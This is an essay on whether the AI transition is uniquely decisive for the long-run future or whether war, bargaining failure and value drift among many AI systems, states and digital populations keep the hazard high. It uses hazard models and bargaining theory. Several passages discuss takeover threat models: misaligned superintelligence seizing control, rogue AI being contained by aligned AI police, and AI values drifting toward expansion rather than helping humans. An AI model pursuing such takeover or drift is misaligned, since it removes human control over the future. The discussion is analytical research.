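# Continuing conflict and value drift among many AI systems after the AI transition

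## The claim that the danger ends with the AI transition, and the challenge to it

Longtermism is the view that the long-run future matters enormously, because civilization might last billions of years and most people who ever live may live in the far future. Many longtermists also think that people alive in this century, or in the next few, have far more influence over that future than people at other times. They call such an influential time the "hinge of history," a phrase from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period."

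The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to match and then exceed humans at nearly all work, including research and war. In one prominent version of the idea, the danger is high during this transition and very low afterward. A critic can agree that the transition is dangerous but doubt that safety follows. Many powerful AI systems, digital populations and rival states might continue to face wars, failed bargains and drift toward worse values for centuries.

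### What makes a time a hinge

Parfit asserted the hinge claim in passing and never argued for it at length. The philosopher MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tried to make it exact by defining the "influentialness" of a time as the expected good that someone can do at that time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. In his earlier essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct work only, to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second. In MacAskill's version, the hinge claim is that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

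MacAskill's definition of influence measures opportunity, not what people do with it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics counts as highly influential, even if they chose not to. A hunter-gatherer whose choices happened to fix the course of the species lived at a pivotal time, but had very little influence in MacAskill's sense because they had no way of knowing it.

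Longtermists who think the decisive moment will come well after the AI transition have a reason to save for it, because money invested at a real return of 5 percent grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the AI transition is the decisive moment, saving for a later one is a mistake.

MacAskill thought the claim unlikely. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million, and he doubted that informal arguments about AI could overcome so low a prior. He also argued that later people should be better at using resources than we are, because scientific and moral knowledge keeps growing. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) criticizes both arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in the definition. MacAskill has since partly revised his view, and a 2025 interview with him by 80,000 Hours has a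 section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history." The challenge from continuing conflict depends almost entirely on what the world looks like once advanced AI exists, whereas neither of MacAskill's arguments depends on that.

### Why advanced AI might make later dangers small

MacAskill describes two worldviews that lead people to the hinge claim. One is the time of perils, a term he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which a civilization gains the power to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to handle that power, and either perishes or reaches safety. The other is value lock-in, in which some technology lets the people or machines in charge at the time entrench their values indefinitely.

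Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* sets out the time-of-perils view in depth, put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. By existential catastrophe he meant human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He attributed almost two-thirds of that risk to misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than humans and has goals that conflict with theirs. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that the first such system might gain a decisive lead, after which its goals would determine how all the resources within reach are used. He called the problem of controlling such a system "probably the last challenge we will ever face."

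Together, these views imply that the AI transition has two possible outcomes. Either AI kills people or permanently takes control of the future from them, perhaps on behalf of a small group, or people stay in control and have AI capable enough to deal with any later threats. In both cases, later generations have little left to decide that matters as much.

This picture also appears outside philosophy. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, titled his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and warned that AI would "test who we are as a species" (Kahn 2026). UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* summarizes the choice he describes as one between a mature, spacefaring civilization and spectacular failure. The metaphor fits the hinge claim closely because people go through adolescence only once.

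The researcher Carl Shulman thinks it quite likely that, if civilization survives, the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries. He wrote this in a September 2022 comment, which the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry reproduces. He was replying to *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post arguing that the chance of catastrophe will stay elevated permanently because old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and the barriers to using them keep falling.

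Five of his seven reasons concern physical resilience. Wealth and technology protect people against natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization stop biological attacks. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war can survive the nuclear winter it causes (cold and darkness from soot that blocks the sun after cities burn). Local production shortens supply chains, so an economy can recover from a disruption. Settlements in space survive a disaster that strikes only one place.

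The sixth reason is that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its makers or humanity intend, blocks threats from misaligned AI. One reader of *The discount rate is not zero* doubted that it could do so 99.9 percent of the time, and thought misaligned AI alone might pose an extinction risk of 1 to 5 percent per century. Shulman replied that a rogue AI is frightening today partly because the solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every living human, and nobody has used that capacity yet. Once aligned AI has expanded into it, Shulman argued, a new rogue AI would have no free resources for explosive growth, and AI police would vastly outnumber it.

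His last reason, a political one, is that advanced technology makes stable policies possible. For example, the same AI police systems could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. States could build and inspect those systems jointly, so that no party had to rely on another's word. Shulman adds that the world will probably end up in some stable situation, "bouncing around until it does."

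Much of the argument rests on that last remark. Suppose that the world passes through one political arrangement after another, and that most of these eventually collapse while a few can last indefinitely. Each collapse gives the world another chance to reach a durable arrangement, and once it reaches one it stays there. (Mathematicians call such a state absorbing.) So given enough time, and provided that nothing fatal happens on the way, the world ends up in a durable arrangement even if nobody planned it. Shulman put the chance of reaching a robust state at more than one half. Leaving aside risks such as the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, he guessed that the *hazard* in that state, meaning the probability per century of an irreversible loss of most of the future's value, would be about one in a million.

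### One power or many

Whether the world settles down depends partly on how many powers it has. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

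The concept of a singleton is much broader than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. So could a moral code that enough agents accept and enforce on one another, or a world in which every advanced culture has converged on the same basic values. A singleton may also contain many different people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. But a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

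In a *multipolar world*, by contrast, several independent powers persist, human or artificial, and none can dictate to the rest. Shulman's jointly built treaty police fall near the border between the two. The states that built them would still exist and disagree, but if the system could defeat any attempt to break it, the arrangement might well count as a singleton on Bostrom's definition.

The main powers in a multipolar world might be AI systems, states and digital populations. AI systems might act for a company or government, or for themselves. States already have armies and territory, and are used to competing with each other. A digital population is a group of minds that run on computers, whether AI systems or emulations of human brains, and that can multiply by copying. These categories overlap, since a state may host a digital population and depend on AI systems to run its armed forces.

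Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, sorts multipolar futures by how many AIs they contain. They range from an oligopoly of a few AIs, which game theory can describe individually, to a population so large that economics and evolutionary theory describe it better. In such a population, AIs might copy themselves until they reach the limit of the available energy.

On the hinge claim, Beren also argues that if one AI is going to rule everything, its makers have a single chance to get its values right. If there are many AIs of similar strength, a badly designed early one does less harm, because the others can contain it (provided that attack isn't too much easier than defense) and its designers can learn from the failure. The outcome then depends less on the first system and more on what happens among the later ones.

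### The challenge in four steps

The argument against the hinge claim runs as follows.

1. Many independent powers persist after the AI transition, and none can dictate to the rest.
2. In each period that follows there is a real chance of war, bargaining breakdown or harmful value drift on a scale that irreversibly destroys most of the future's value.
3. Nothing ends this condition.
4. So hazard stays high, and the AI transition is one dangerous period among many.

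The world is multipolar now. In the newsletter *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, describes powerful AI under development by "a variety of actors in a variety of countries," all locked in competition. To reach the first premise from there, the critic has to assume that nobody pulls decisively ahead. According to Beren, pulling ahead would require a self-improving AI to double its capability in much less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, as now seems common, a lead of a few months allows very few doublings.

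In the second premise, *bargaining breakdown* means failure to reach an agreement that every party would have preferred to what happened. *Value drift* means change over time in the values that guide powerful agents, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone chose it. The word "irreversibly" makes the premise demanding, because it requires some conflicts to be of a kind from which nobody recovers. A history full of conflict is not enough, since the twentieth century had two world wars and the long-run future stayed open.

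A larger number of rivals may make that more likely. One commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* observed that policing good enough for one pair of nuclear rivals might be far too weak for a cold war among twenty. The danger also doesn't depend on AI systems disobeying their owners. The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which AI capable of improving itself spreads from holder to holder until there is a disaster, because those who had it first lacked the nerve to stop the spread, or tried and failed. Trying to stop the spread by sabotage and surveillance might escalate to nuclear war.

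The critic's third premise directly contradicts Shulman, who expects the bouncing to stop. The critic can reply that no arrangement among rivals lasts, so the world keeps bouncing. Or the critic can accept that the world settles, but argue that it settles into a standoff among rivals that no party can escape and that carries some chance of disaster every century.

The hinge claim is about influence, so a high hazard after the transition challenges it only if people can still reduce that hazard. People in later centuries who face a comparable danger, and have comparable means of reducing it, are in much the same position as people during the transition. MacAskill adds that if extinction risk stays high indefinitely, humanity cannot expect a very long future, and the case for the enormous value of reducing the risk today no longer holds. How high the hazard must be, and for how long, can be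 calculated.

### Two ways to lose the future

The second premise covers two kinds of loss. One is destruction, in which a war or a weapon kills everyone or damages civilization beyond recovery. The other is worsening values, which need not kill anyone. Cities and computers keep running and the economy may even grow, but the agents in charge no longer care about the things that would have made the future good. Bostrom's list of problems a singleton could solve has separate entries for arms races that end in enormous destruction and for evolutionary pathways that lead to "radically dystopian outcomes."

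Beren sketches two ways the values of AI systems might worsen even if most of them start out well aligned. The first is competition. An AI that spends part of its effort on helping humans has less left for building colony ships than an AI that cares only about expansion, so the expansionists end up with most of the territory. The second is drift, which can happen without competition. AIs keep learning, reflecting and picking up opinions from one another, and even if their values change at random, nearly every possible change moves them away from what humans want.

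The critic needs to show only that one of the two kinds of loss, destruction or value drift, could continue after the transition. Values could still decay behind secure borders, even if defense required so few resources compared with attack that no war was ever worth starting. And powers that had permanently fixed their values could still fight if those values were incompatible. A defender of the hinge claim therefore has to show that both dangers fade after the transition, but the first five of Shulman's reasons address only destruction. Immunity to plagues and nuclear winter, for example, would keep people alive but wouldn't determine what they or their machines will want.

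## How much continuing danger would undo the hinge claim

Even a small hazard is fatal if it never ends. At a hazard of 1 percent per century, a civilization has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 centuries and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000. So even a modest hazard after the AI transition could threaten the hinge claim, if it lasts long enough and people can still reduce it. Some simple models show how large the hazard would have to be and how long it would have to last. The hazards in the worked examples are illustrations, not forecasts.

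### What a safer century is worth

Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised the simplest of these models. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* to argue that high risk weakens the case for reducing risk. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of catastrophe, r, and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. Thorstad has extinction in mind, but the calculation also works for value drift that leaves a world worth very little.

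If someone cuts this century's hazard, r, by a fraction f and leaves the hazard in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If the hazard is 20 percent and the cut is one tenth, the chance rises by 2 percentage points.

People who survive get the next century, a 1 − r chance of the one after it, a (1 − r)² chance of the one after that, and so on. If each century is worth v, the expected total is v/r, so a hazard r of 20 percent per century makes survival worth five centuries.

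The gain from the cut is the added chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

f × r × v/r = f × v

If the hazard is the same every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the hazard is. A higher hazard means there is more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and these effects exactly offset each other. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the hazard is 20 percent or 2 percent. Removing all of it would add only one century of expected value.

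Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* considers a case where value grows with the square of time, so the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times the present one. Cutting this century's hazard by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the hazard is 20 percent in every century, and about 5 million times if it is 0.02 percent. Growth therefore greatly strengthens the case for safety, but mainly when the continuing hazard is already tiny.

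A forum *Summary* of another Thorstad paper, on mistakes in the mathematics of existential risk, reports a similar threshold from a model by Christian Tarsney. Suppose people settle space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light and fill every region to capacity. Reducing existential risk then does more good than a comparison project with near-term benefits, but only while the hazard stays below about 1.34 percent per century. If settlers take 1,000 years to fill each planet before moving on, the limit drops to about 0.145 percent.

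### When the danger falls

Defenders of the hinge claim don't expect the hazard to stay constant. If it is r in this century and q in every later one, surviving this century is worth v/q, and cutting this century's hazard by a fraction f is worth f × v × r/q. The value of that cut depends mainly on the ratio of present to later hazard, as the table shows for a present hazard of 20 percent.

| Hazard in each later century | Value of surviving this century | Value of cutting this century's hazard from 20% to 18% |
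|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 0.1 century |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 2 centuries |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 200 centuries |

(These figures count every century that people live to see begin. Thorstad counts only those they get through, so he values survival at 4, 99 and 9,999 centuries.)

If the later hazard is 1 percent per century, surviving the AI transition gains people about 10,000 years on average, while longtermists hope for billions. In the robust state that Shulman describes, the hazard is about one in a million per century and the average is 100 million years. According to the forum *Summary*, even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years requires a hazard of no more than about two in a million per century.

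Thorstad describes Sagan's time of perils as a period of several centuries in which hazard is high, after which it drops to a low level if humanity survives. He thinks this *time of perils hypothesis* is the best way to defend the claims that present risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. But the dangerous period also has to be short. If hazard is 20 percent per century during the perils and 0.01 percent afterward, cutting this century's hazard by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the perils last two centuries and about 27 if they last ten. If they last fifty, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity almost certainly won't reach safety whatever people do now.

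*High risk, low reward* compares this with a personal choice. Someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, should spend heavily on staying alive. If the same daily danger lasts all year, they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

### Important but not unique

Those sums measure how much someone gains by making the present safer. The hinge claim also depends on how the present compares with other times, and that comparison can give a different result.

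Suppose ten centuries, starting with this one, each carry a 10 percent hazard, and permanent safety follows. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Cutting the hazard in one century to 9 percent changes one factor from 0.90 to 0.91, which raises the chance of reaching safety by about 1.1 percent of its former value, whichever century it is. If the safe period is long enough, the present is hugely important, but so are the nine centuries after it.

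Someone alive in the last dangerous century is even better placed. Cutting the risk in that century from 10 to 9 percent raises the chance of reaching safety by a full percentage point. The same cut today raises it by only about 0.4 points, because nine more dangerous centuries follow. But there is only a 39 percent chance that anyone will be alive in the last century to make the cut, so from today's perspective that century has no advantage.

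In another case, the AI transition carries a 30 percent hazard and each of the next ten centuries carries 2 percent, again followed by safety. Cutting the transition's hazard by a tenth, to 27 percent, multiplies the chance of eventual safety by 1.043. Cutting a later century's hazard by a tenth, to 1.8 percent, multiplies it by only 1.002. The gain from the transition is about twenty times as large, so by this measure the transition looks like a hinge even though the danger continues.

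But this result depends on what the same effort can achieve at different times. If it removes one percentage point of hazard in any century, the transition's advantage nearly vanishes. Cutting the hazard from 30 to 29 percent multiplies the chance of eventual safety by 1.014, and cutting it from 2 to 1 percent multiplies it by 1.010. The transition keeps more of its advantage if the last percentage point of risk is much harder to remove than the first, which is probably true if people take the easiest precautions first.

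The later danger also accumulates. At 2 percent per century, the combined risk is about 18 percent after ten centuries and reaches the transition's 30 percent after about eighteen. So the AI transition could be by far the most dangerous century, and most of the total danger could still come later.

Intermittent danger could also undo the hinge claim. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* proposes a "Great Filters Hypothesis," in which humanity faces one or more periods of unusually high risk, separated by calmer ones. The time of perils is the version with only one such period. Rethink Priorities considers the general version more plausible, and suggests that if AI is the first filter, later ones might include unfriendly aliens or the death of the sun. A war among AI-run states several centuries after the transition would fit this pattern.

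### If rivalry can end

The examples so far fix the length of the dangerous period in advance, but a rivalry might have no set end date. Suppose that in each century the rivalry ends in catastrophe with chance a, settles permanently into a safe state with chance s, and otherwise continues as before.

Call the chance of eventual catastrophe P. Catastrophe may come this century, with chance a, or the rivalry may continue, with chance 1 − a − s, in which case the next century starts from exactly the same position. So P = a + (1 − a − s) × P, and solving for P gives

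P = a/(a + s)

With a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 5 percent chance of settlement in each century, the chance of eventual catastrophe is one in six, or about 17 percent, and the rivalry lasts about 17 centuries on average. If the chance of settlement is also 1 percent per century, the chance of eventual catastrophe rises to one half. If settlement never happens, any constant chance of catastrophe above zero makes eventual catastrophe certain.

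The final outcome depends only on the ratio of the chance of catastrophe to the chance of settlement in each century. Halving the first or doubling the second in every century lowers the 17 percent to about 9 percent. A critic who wants to show that continuing rivalry is ruinous therefore has to show both that war is possible and that any safe way out is unlikely on the same timescale.

This model only partly supports the hinge claim. People in the tenth unsettled century face the same chances as people in the first, and can do as much good by improving them. As of today, there is an even chance that the matter will be settled one way or the other within about eleven centuries. On that timescale, the turning point would last more than a thousand years, and the AI transition would be its beginning.

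A world can also become safe gradually, if the hazard falls toward zero quickly enough. If the hazard were 10 percent this century and halved every century after that, the total risk over all time would be less than 20 percent. But if it fell only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, with each halving taking twice as long as the last, the risks would add up without limit and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

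### Averaging over an unknown hazard

Nobody knows what the hazard will be in the year 2500, and this uncertainty helps defenders of the hinge claim.

Suppose the later hazard is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.01 percent per century. Surviving the transition is worth 5 centuries in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The average is just over 5,000 centuries, about half of what survival would be worth if the lower hazard were certain. Averaging the hazards instead would give about 10 percent and wrongly put the value of survival at ten centuries. This is the reasoning behind Shulman's view that a better-than-even chance of a robust state is enough to give civilization a very long life expectancy.

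The low-hazard case still contributes more centuries than the high-hazard case even when low hazard is much less likely. At a probability of 1 percent, it contributes 100 centuries, while the high-hazard case contributes about 5. The two contributions are equal only when the probability of low hazard falls to about one in 2,000.

Thorstad argues that the low-hazard case deserves little credence. He calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and rejects several reasons for it, including the idea that humanity will grow wiser and more united. He argues that unity can do only so much, because the largest countries already contain over 15 percent of the world's people and many others contain at least 5 percent. Merging such countries into one actor would multiply the number of people it protects by at most twenty, making existential safety at most twenty times as important to it. This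 calculation leaves out that merged countries would no longer fight each other, which could matter more for a hazard that comes mainly from rivalry.

Thorstad also doubts that settling other planets would help soon enough. Space settlements protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only about one in ten thousand. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligent machine could take control of all life on Earth and then fail against a few colonists on Mars.

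Thorstad doesn't assess the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period. In a footnote, he sets it aside as too large a question for one paper. When Riley Harris summarized *High risk, low reward* on a forum, a commenter objected that advanced AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Thorstad's arguments might justify a low credence in safety through wisdom or space settlement, but putting the total probability of reaching safety below one in 2,000 would also require a strong case against the AI route.

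David Bernard, in a report for Rethink Priorities, divides that route into 18 premises. They include that aligned AI can stop any misaligned AI that comes later, that it stays aligned indefinitely, and that no bad actor can ever control an AI that simply follows its developers' aims. Bernard also suggests that great-power war may be harder for AI to prevent than natural disasters, and that AI might make it worse by speeding up arms races. If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, a credence of 50 percent in each gives 0.00038 percent for the whole argument, and 75 percent in each gives 0.56 percent.

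Bernard rightly warns against taking these figures seriously. The premises are not independent, since an AI that can prevent engineered pandemics can probably also stop a rogue AI. Several concern population ethics or animal welfare and have no effect on hazard. But the range of figures shows how much the average depends on judgment. With a probability of 0.56 percent, a later hazard of 0.01 percent adds 56 centuries to the average, and with a probability of 0.00038 percent it adds less than four years.

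Averaging also makes long but temporary danger better support for the critic than permanent danger. If the hazard stays at 20 percent forever, nobody at any time can do much for the long-run future, so this case adds almost nothing to the average. If ten dangerous centuries lead to lasting safety, the future is worth a great deal and people in each of those centuries can help to secure it. This case still matters to the average, and in it the AI transition is not unique.

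### Why rich societies might become safer

Thorstad considers one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis to be an economic one, drawn from an earlier model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In that model, consumption drives existential risk, and society can make itself safer by shifting workers into safety work. Thorstad objected that the risks people worry about most come from new technology, such as AI and engineered pathogens, not from consumption.

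*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents a newer version in which technology advances steadily and each advance raises the hazard unless someone counteracts it. A planner for all of civilization decides how much potential consumption to give up for safety, by spending on safety measures or banning risky production. While people are poor, extra consumption matters so much to them that the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rises. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose. After a certain point, the planner gives up more and more, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

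The hazard in the model is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people consume. Avoiding eventual catastrophe depends on two conditions. First, the hazard would have to fall if consumption stayed constant and all further growth went into safety, which requires β to be greater than α. Second, each doubling of consumption has to add less to welfare than the one before. If each doubling adds the same amount, the hazard still falls, but too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe.

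Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses values that put today's hazard at about 0.1 percent per year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and civilization has roughly a 65 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. In the long run the hazard falls by about 0.4 percent per year, so it takes some 170 years to halve. By a rough calculation from these figures, only about a third of the remaining danger comes in the next hundred years. The simulated time of perils therefore lasts for centuries, and nothing in the simulation singles out a brief AI transition as decisive.

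Rival powers have no common planner. *High risk, low reward* points out that safety is a global public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays, so each country prefers to leave the cost to others. Suppose two equal powers share the world, and each counts only its own half of the benefit when deciding how much to spend on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations, this is like halving the value the planner puts on the future. The turning point comes later and, with the values from their simulation, the hazard after it is about three quarters higher at each level of technology. But the hazard still falls toward zero, so this underspending doesn't make the danger permanent.

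The condition that β exceeds α is more vulnerable. Much of what a state spends on its own security threatens other states, which respond in kind. If two powers put all their growth into defense and end up with more and faster weapons, the hazard may rise even though neither consumes more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when safety spending can't outpace the danger from technology, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption shrinks to nothing. They also warn that severe and lasting policy failure can overturn their conclusion that faster growth makes civilization safer.

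Their model separates *state risk*, which people face while they remain at a given level of technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from developing something new. In the hinge claim, AI is mainly a transition risk that ends once people have built the technology safely. A standoff between powers that already have advanced weapons is a state risk, because it continues even if nobody invents anything again. If a state risk stays constant, it eventually ends in catastrophe.

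### Who can change the hazard

People have more risk to reduce when the hazard is high, but their influence also depends on whether they know how to reduce it and have the means to do so. In the example of ten centuries at 10 percent, suppose a certain sum spent today would reduce this century's hazard only to 9.9 percent, because people have little idea how AI-run states would fight or bargain. People in the tenth century, with long experience of such states, could reduce theirs to 5 percent for the same sum. The money would then add fifty times as much to the chance of reaching safety if spent in the tenth century, although the hazard was the same in both.

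Later people will also know more about how dangerous their world is. Someone who initially thinks that a 20 percent risk of catastrophe per century and a 0.01 percent risk are equally likely should, after ten centuries without a catastrophe, be about 90 percent confident in the lower figure.

MacAskill's case for saving resources for later rests on this expected growth in knowledge and on compound interest. A 10 percent hazard in each of the next two centuries would leave an 81 percent chance that anyone will be there to spend the money, which would reduce the 17,000-fold return only to an expected 14,000-fold.

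That makes saving look better than it is. The outcome of a contest between powers depends on the share of the world's resources each controls. If the world economy grows at 3 percent per year, a fund that earns 5 percent increases its share only about 47-fold. The fund also has to survive war and confiscation, and its managers have to keep caring about its original purpose.

Mogensen disputes the argument from growing knowledge. He also objects that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous, and this objection has some force here because an extra dollar might do more good in the tenth century than now, while the people alive during the AI transition together still decide more about the future than those of any later century.

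People alive during the transition might set the hazard that everyone after them inherits. Suppose the hazard is 30 percent for the transition and 1 percent for every later century. Cutting the transition's hazard by a tenth adds three centuries of expected value, while permanently cutting the later hazard by a tenth adds almost eight. People who write the first treaties between AI-run powers, or design the systems that control their weapons, might be able to lower the later hazard in this way.

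Thorstad doubts that anyone can affect such distant centuries, and asks whether today's institutions will still exist, or have descendants, millions of years from now. Rethink Priorities finds that reducing risk is very valuable only if the reduction lasts, which it says may be implausible. If they are right, each generation has to deal with its own hazard, and continuing danger makes the AI transition less special. But if the early arrangements last and later powers can't renegotiate them, continuing danger makes the transition matter more, because nobody can later reduce the hazard it leaves.

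## Why highly capable powers might still go to war

The critic of the hinge claim expects the powers that emerge from the AI transition to keep fighting, or at least to remain at serious risk of war. An obvious reply is that very capable powers would avoid war because it destroys things both sides want. If both sides can foresee how a war would end, they should agree to something close to that outcome without fighting.

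In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would all prefer to a risky and destructive war. He found essentially two reasons why they might still fight. States have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have reason to misrepresent, and they can't always trust each other to keep a deal. Even rational states can face both problems, so greater intelligence won't automatically remove them.

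### Why a deal should beat war

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the winner would take the whole prize, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war is worth 50 to A (60 − 10) and 30 to B (40 − 10). Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both.

Political scientists call this the bargaining range. It is 20 wide because the two sides together save 20 by not fighting. A change in strength moves the range but doesn't close it. If A's chance of victory rises to 90 percent, for example, the range runs from 80 to 100.

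Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that as long as war is destructive and both sides know all the facts, a state does better to make whatever concessions will satisfy a dissatisfied rival than to fight it. The rival needs only as much as it expects to get from war, so the state making the concessions keeps everything the fighting would have destroyed.

A and B could draw lots for a prize that seems impossible to divide, such as a holy site. If A had a 60 percent chance of winning a war, it would get a 60 percent chance in the draw, and both sides would avoid the losses from fighting. Powell concludes that the problem with indivisible prizes is trust, because the loser of the draw might reject the result and fight anyway.

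### When the sides disagree about who would win

The bargaining range can vanish if the two sides disagree about who is likely to win. Suppose A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of victory and B thinks A's chance is 40 percent. A expects 70 from a war and won't accept less. B expects 50 from a war, so it will concede at most 50, and no division satisfies both.

Two rational powers, A and B, should reach similar estimates if they pooled everything they knew. But a weak A gains by pretending to be strong, so B can't simply believe A when it claims to be strong, even if the claim is true.

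B may risk war even if it knows it could be wrong about A's strength. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 percent chance of victory, or weak, with a 40 percent chance, and B can make one final offer. A strong A will accept no less than 70, and a weak A no less than 30. If B offers 70, it is sure of peace and keeps 30. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when A is weak and gets a war worth 10 when A is strong, for an average of 40. B therefore does better with the low offer, even though it carries a 50 percent chance of war. B would make the safe offer only if it thought the chance of a strong A was above two-thirds.

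Powell thinks private information explains how wars begin better than why they last. Fighting reveals each side's strength, so after a few years both sides in a civil war usually understand each other well. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

Better information can even make war more likely. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made repeated concessions. It went to war after it became more confident about his aims, because it then believed he wanted more than it was willing to give.

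### When power is about to shift

A *commitment problem* arises when a deal that would benefit everyone fails because some party can't be trusted to keep it later. Changes in relative power create such problems even when both sides know everything.

Suppose the prize yields 100 in each of three periods, and the winner of a war receives the yield from then on. A's chance of winning is 60 percent in the first period but will drop to 20 percent afterward, perhaps because B is improving its AI faster. War now gives A a 60 percent chance of 300, which is worth 180, or 170 after costs.

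If the two stay at peace, B can offer A at most the whole 100 in the first period. From the second period on, B would have an 80 percent chance of winning the remaining 200 in a war. Fighting for it would be worth 150 to B, so B won't settle for less, which leaves A at most 50. The best peace that B will later honor is therefore worth only 150 to A, so A attacks.

Both sides would prefer a plan that gave A 180 and B 120 over the three periods to a war, which is worth 110 to B. But under that plan B would have to leave A at least 80 over the last two periods, when B will be strong enough to insist on a larger share for itself.

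Powell shows that war breaks out when the shift in power over one period exceeds what peace saves. In the example, B can secure 110 by fighting now and 150 by fighting in the next period, a rise of 40, which is more than the 20 that peace saves. A would keep the peace if it expected its chance of victory to fall no lower than 30 percent.

The speed of the decline in A's chance matters as much as its size. If A's chance fell to 40 percent in the second period and to 20 percent only in the third, B could credibly offer A up to 190, and A would have no reason to attack. Powell finds the same mechanism in surprise attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that make their holder stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

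A would attack even if any war between A and B had a 5 percent chance of destroying the whole prize. That risk would make B more cautious too, which would raise the value of the best peace to 158 for A, but war now would still be worth 161. A's calculation covers only three periods and leaves out everyone who might have lived later, so a war could be a reasonable gamble for the power that starts it while being a terrible one for the long-run future.

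Powers may also go to war without any shift in power between them. Powell shows that a state may fight because deterring a rival forever can cost more than eliminating it once. If two equal powers each receive 50 a year and spend 15 of it on arms, each has 35 left in peacetime. War would give each an even chance of receiving 100 a year with nobody left to deter, which averages 50. Over a century, that gain of 15 a year makes war worthwhile if it costs each side less than 1,500, or fifteen years of their combined income. Over a thousand years, the threshold is ten times higher. Powers that expect to live very long and care about the distant future might therefore have more reason to fight than governments that think a few years ahead. Both would do better still to disarm, but only if they trusted each other.

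The AI transition will probably bring unusually large and fast shifts in power, as one company or state after another automates its research. If technology later approaches limits that everyone can reach, sudden leads should become rarer, and such shifts should become a weaker cause of war. This supports the hinge claim. But the cause would persist if some powers kept growing faster than others, for instance by copying digital minds or settling new territory.

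### What AI systems could do about it

AI systems might solve these problems in ways that human leaders can't. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* examines this possibility for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which have at least broadly human abilities. He counts a conflict as costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved. According to Clifton, rational agents end up in such conflicts because they have private information, can't commit to a peaceful settlement, or fail to coordinate. The main example of failed coordination is two agents that bind themselves to incompatible demands before either knows what the other has done.

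If an agent can prove how strong it is, private information may disappear without any agreement. The strongest agents gain by giving proof. Rivals then conclude that any agent that offers no proof is weaker, so the next strongest gain by giving proof too. This continues until only the weakest have nothing to gain from proof, and rivals can infer their weakness from its absence.

Powers can't safely prove their strength to each other when the proof exposes a vulnerability. Clifton imagines an agent whose strength depends on a secret military technology. If the agent reveals how the technology works, its rival learns how strong the agent is but may also learn how to defeat it.

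To get around this, each side could make a copy of itself, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only what the two sides need for a bargain. In the example of the single prize, that might be only the figure of 60 percent. Alternatively, an agent could reveal its secret only after its rival had committed not to exploit it. Clifton cites his proof with Anthony DiGiovanni that agents that can disclose information on such conditions and make binding commitments always have an outcome available that avoids costly conflict.

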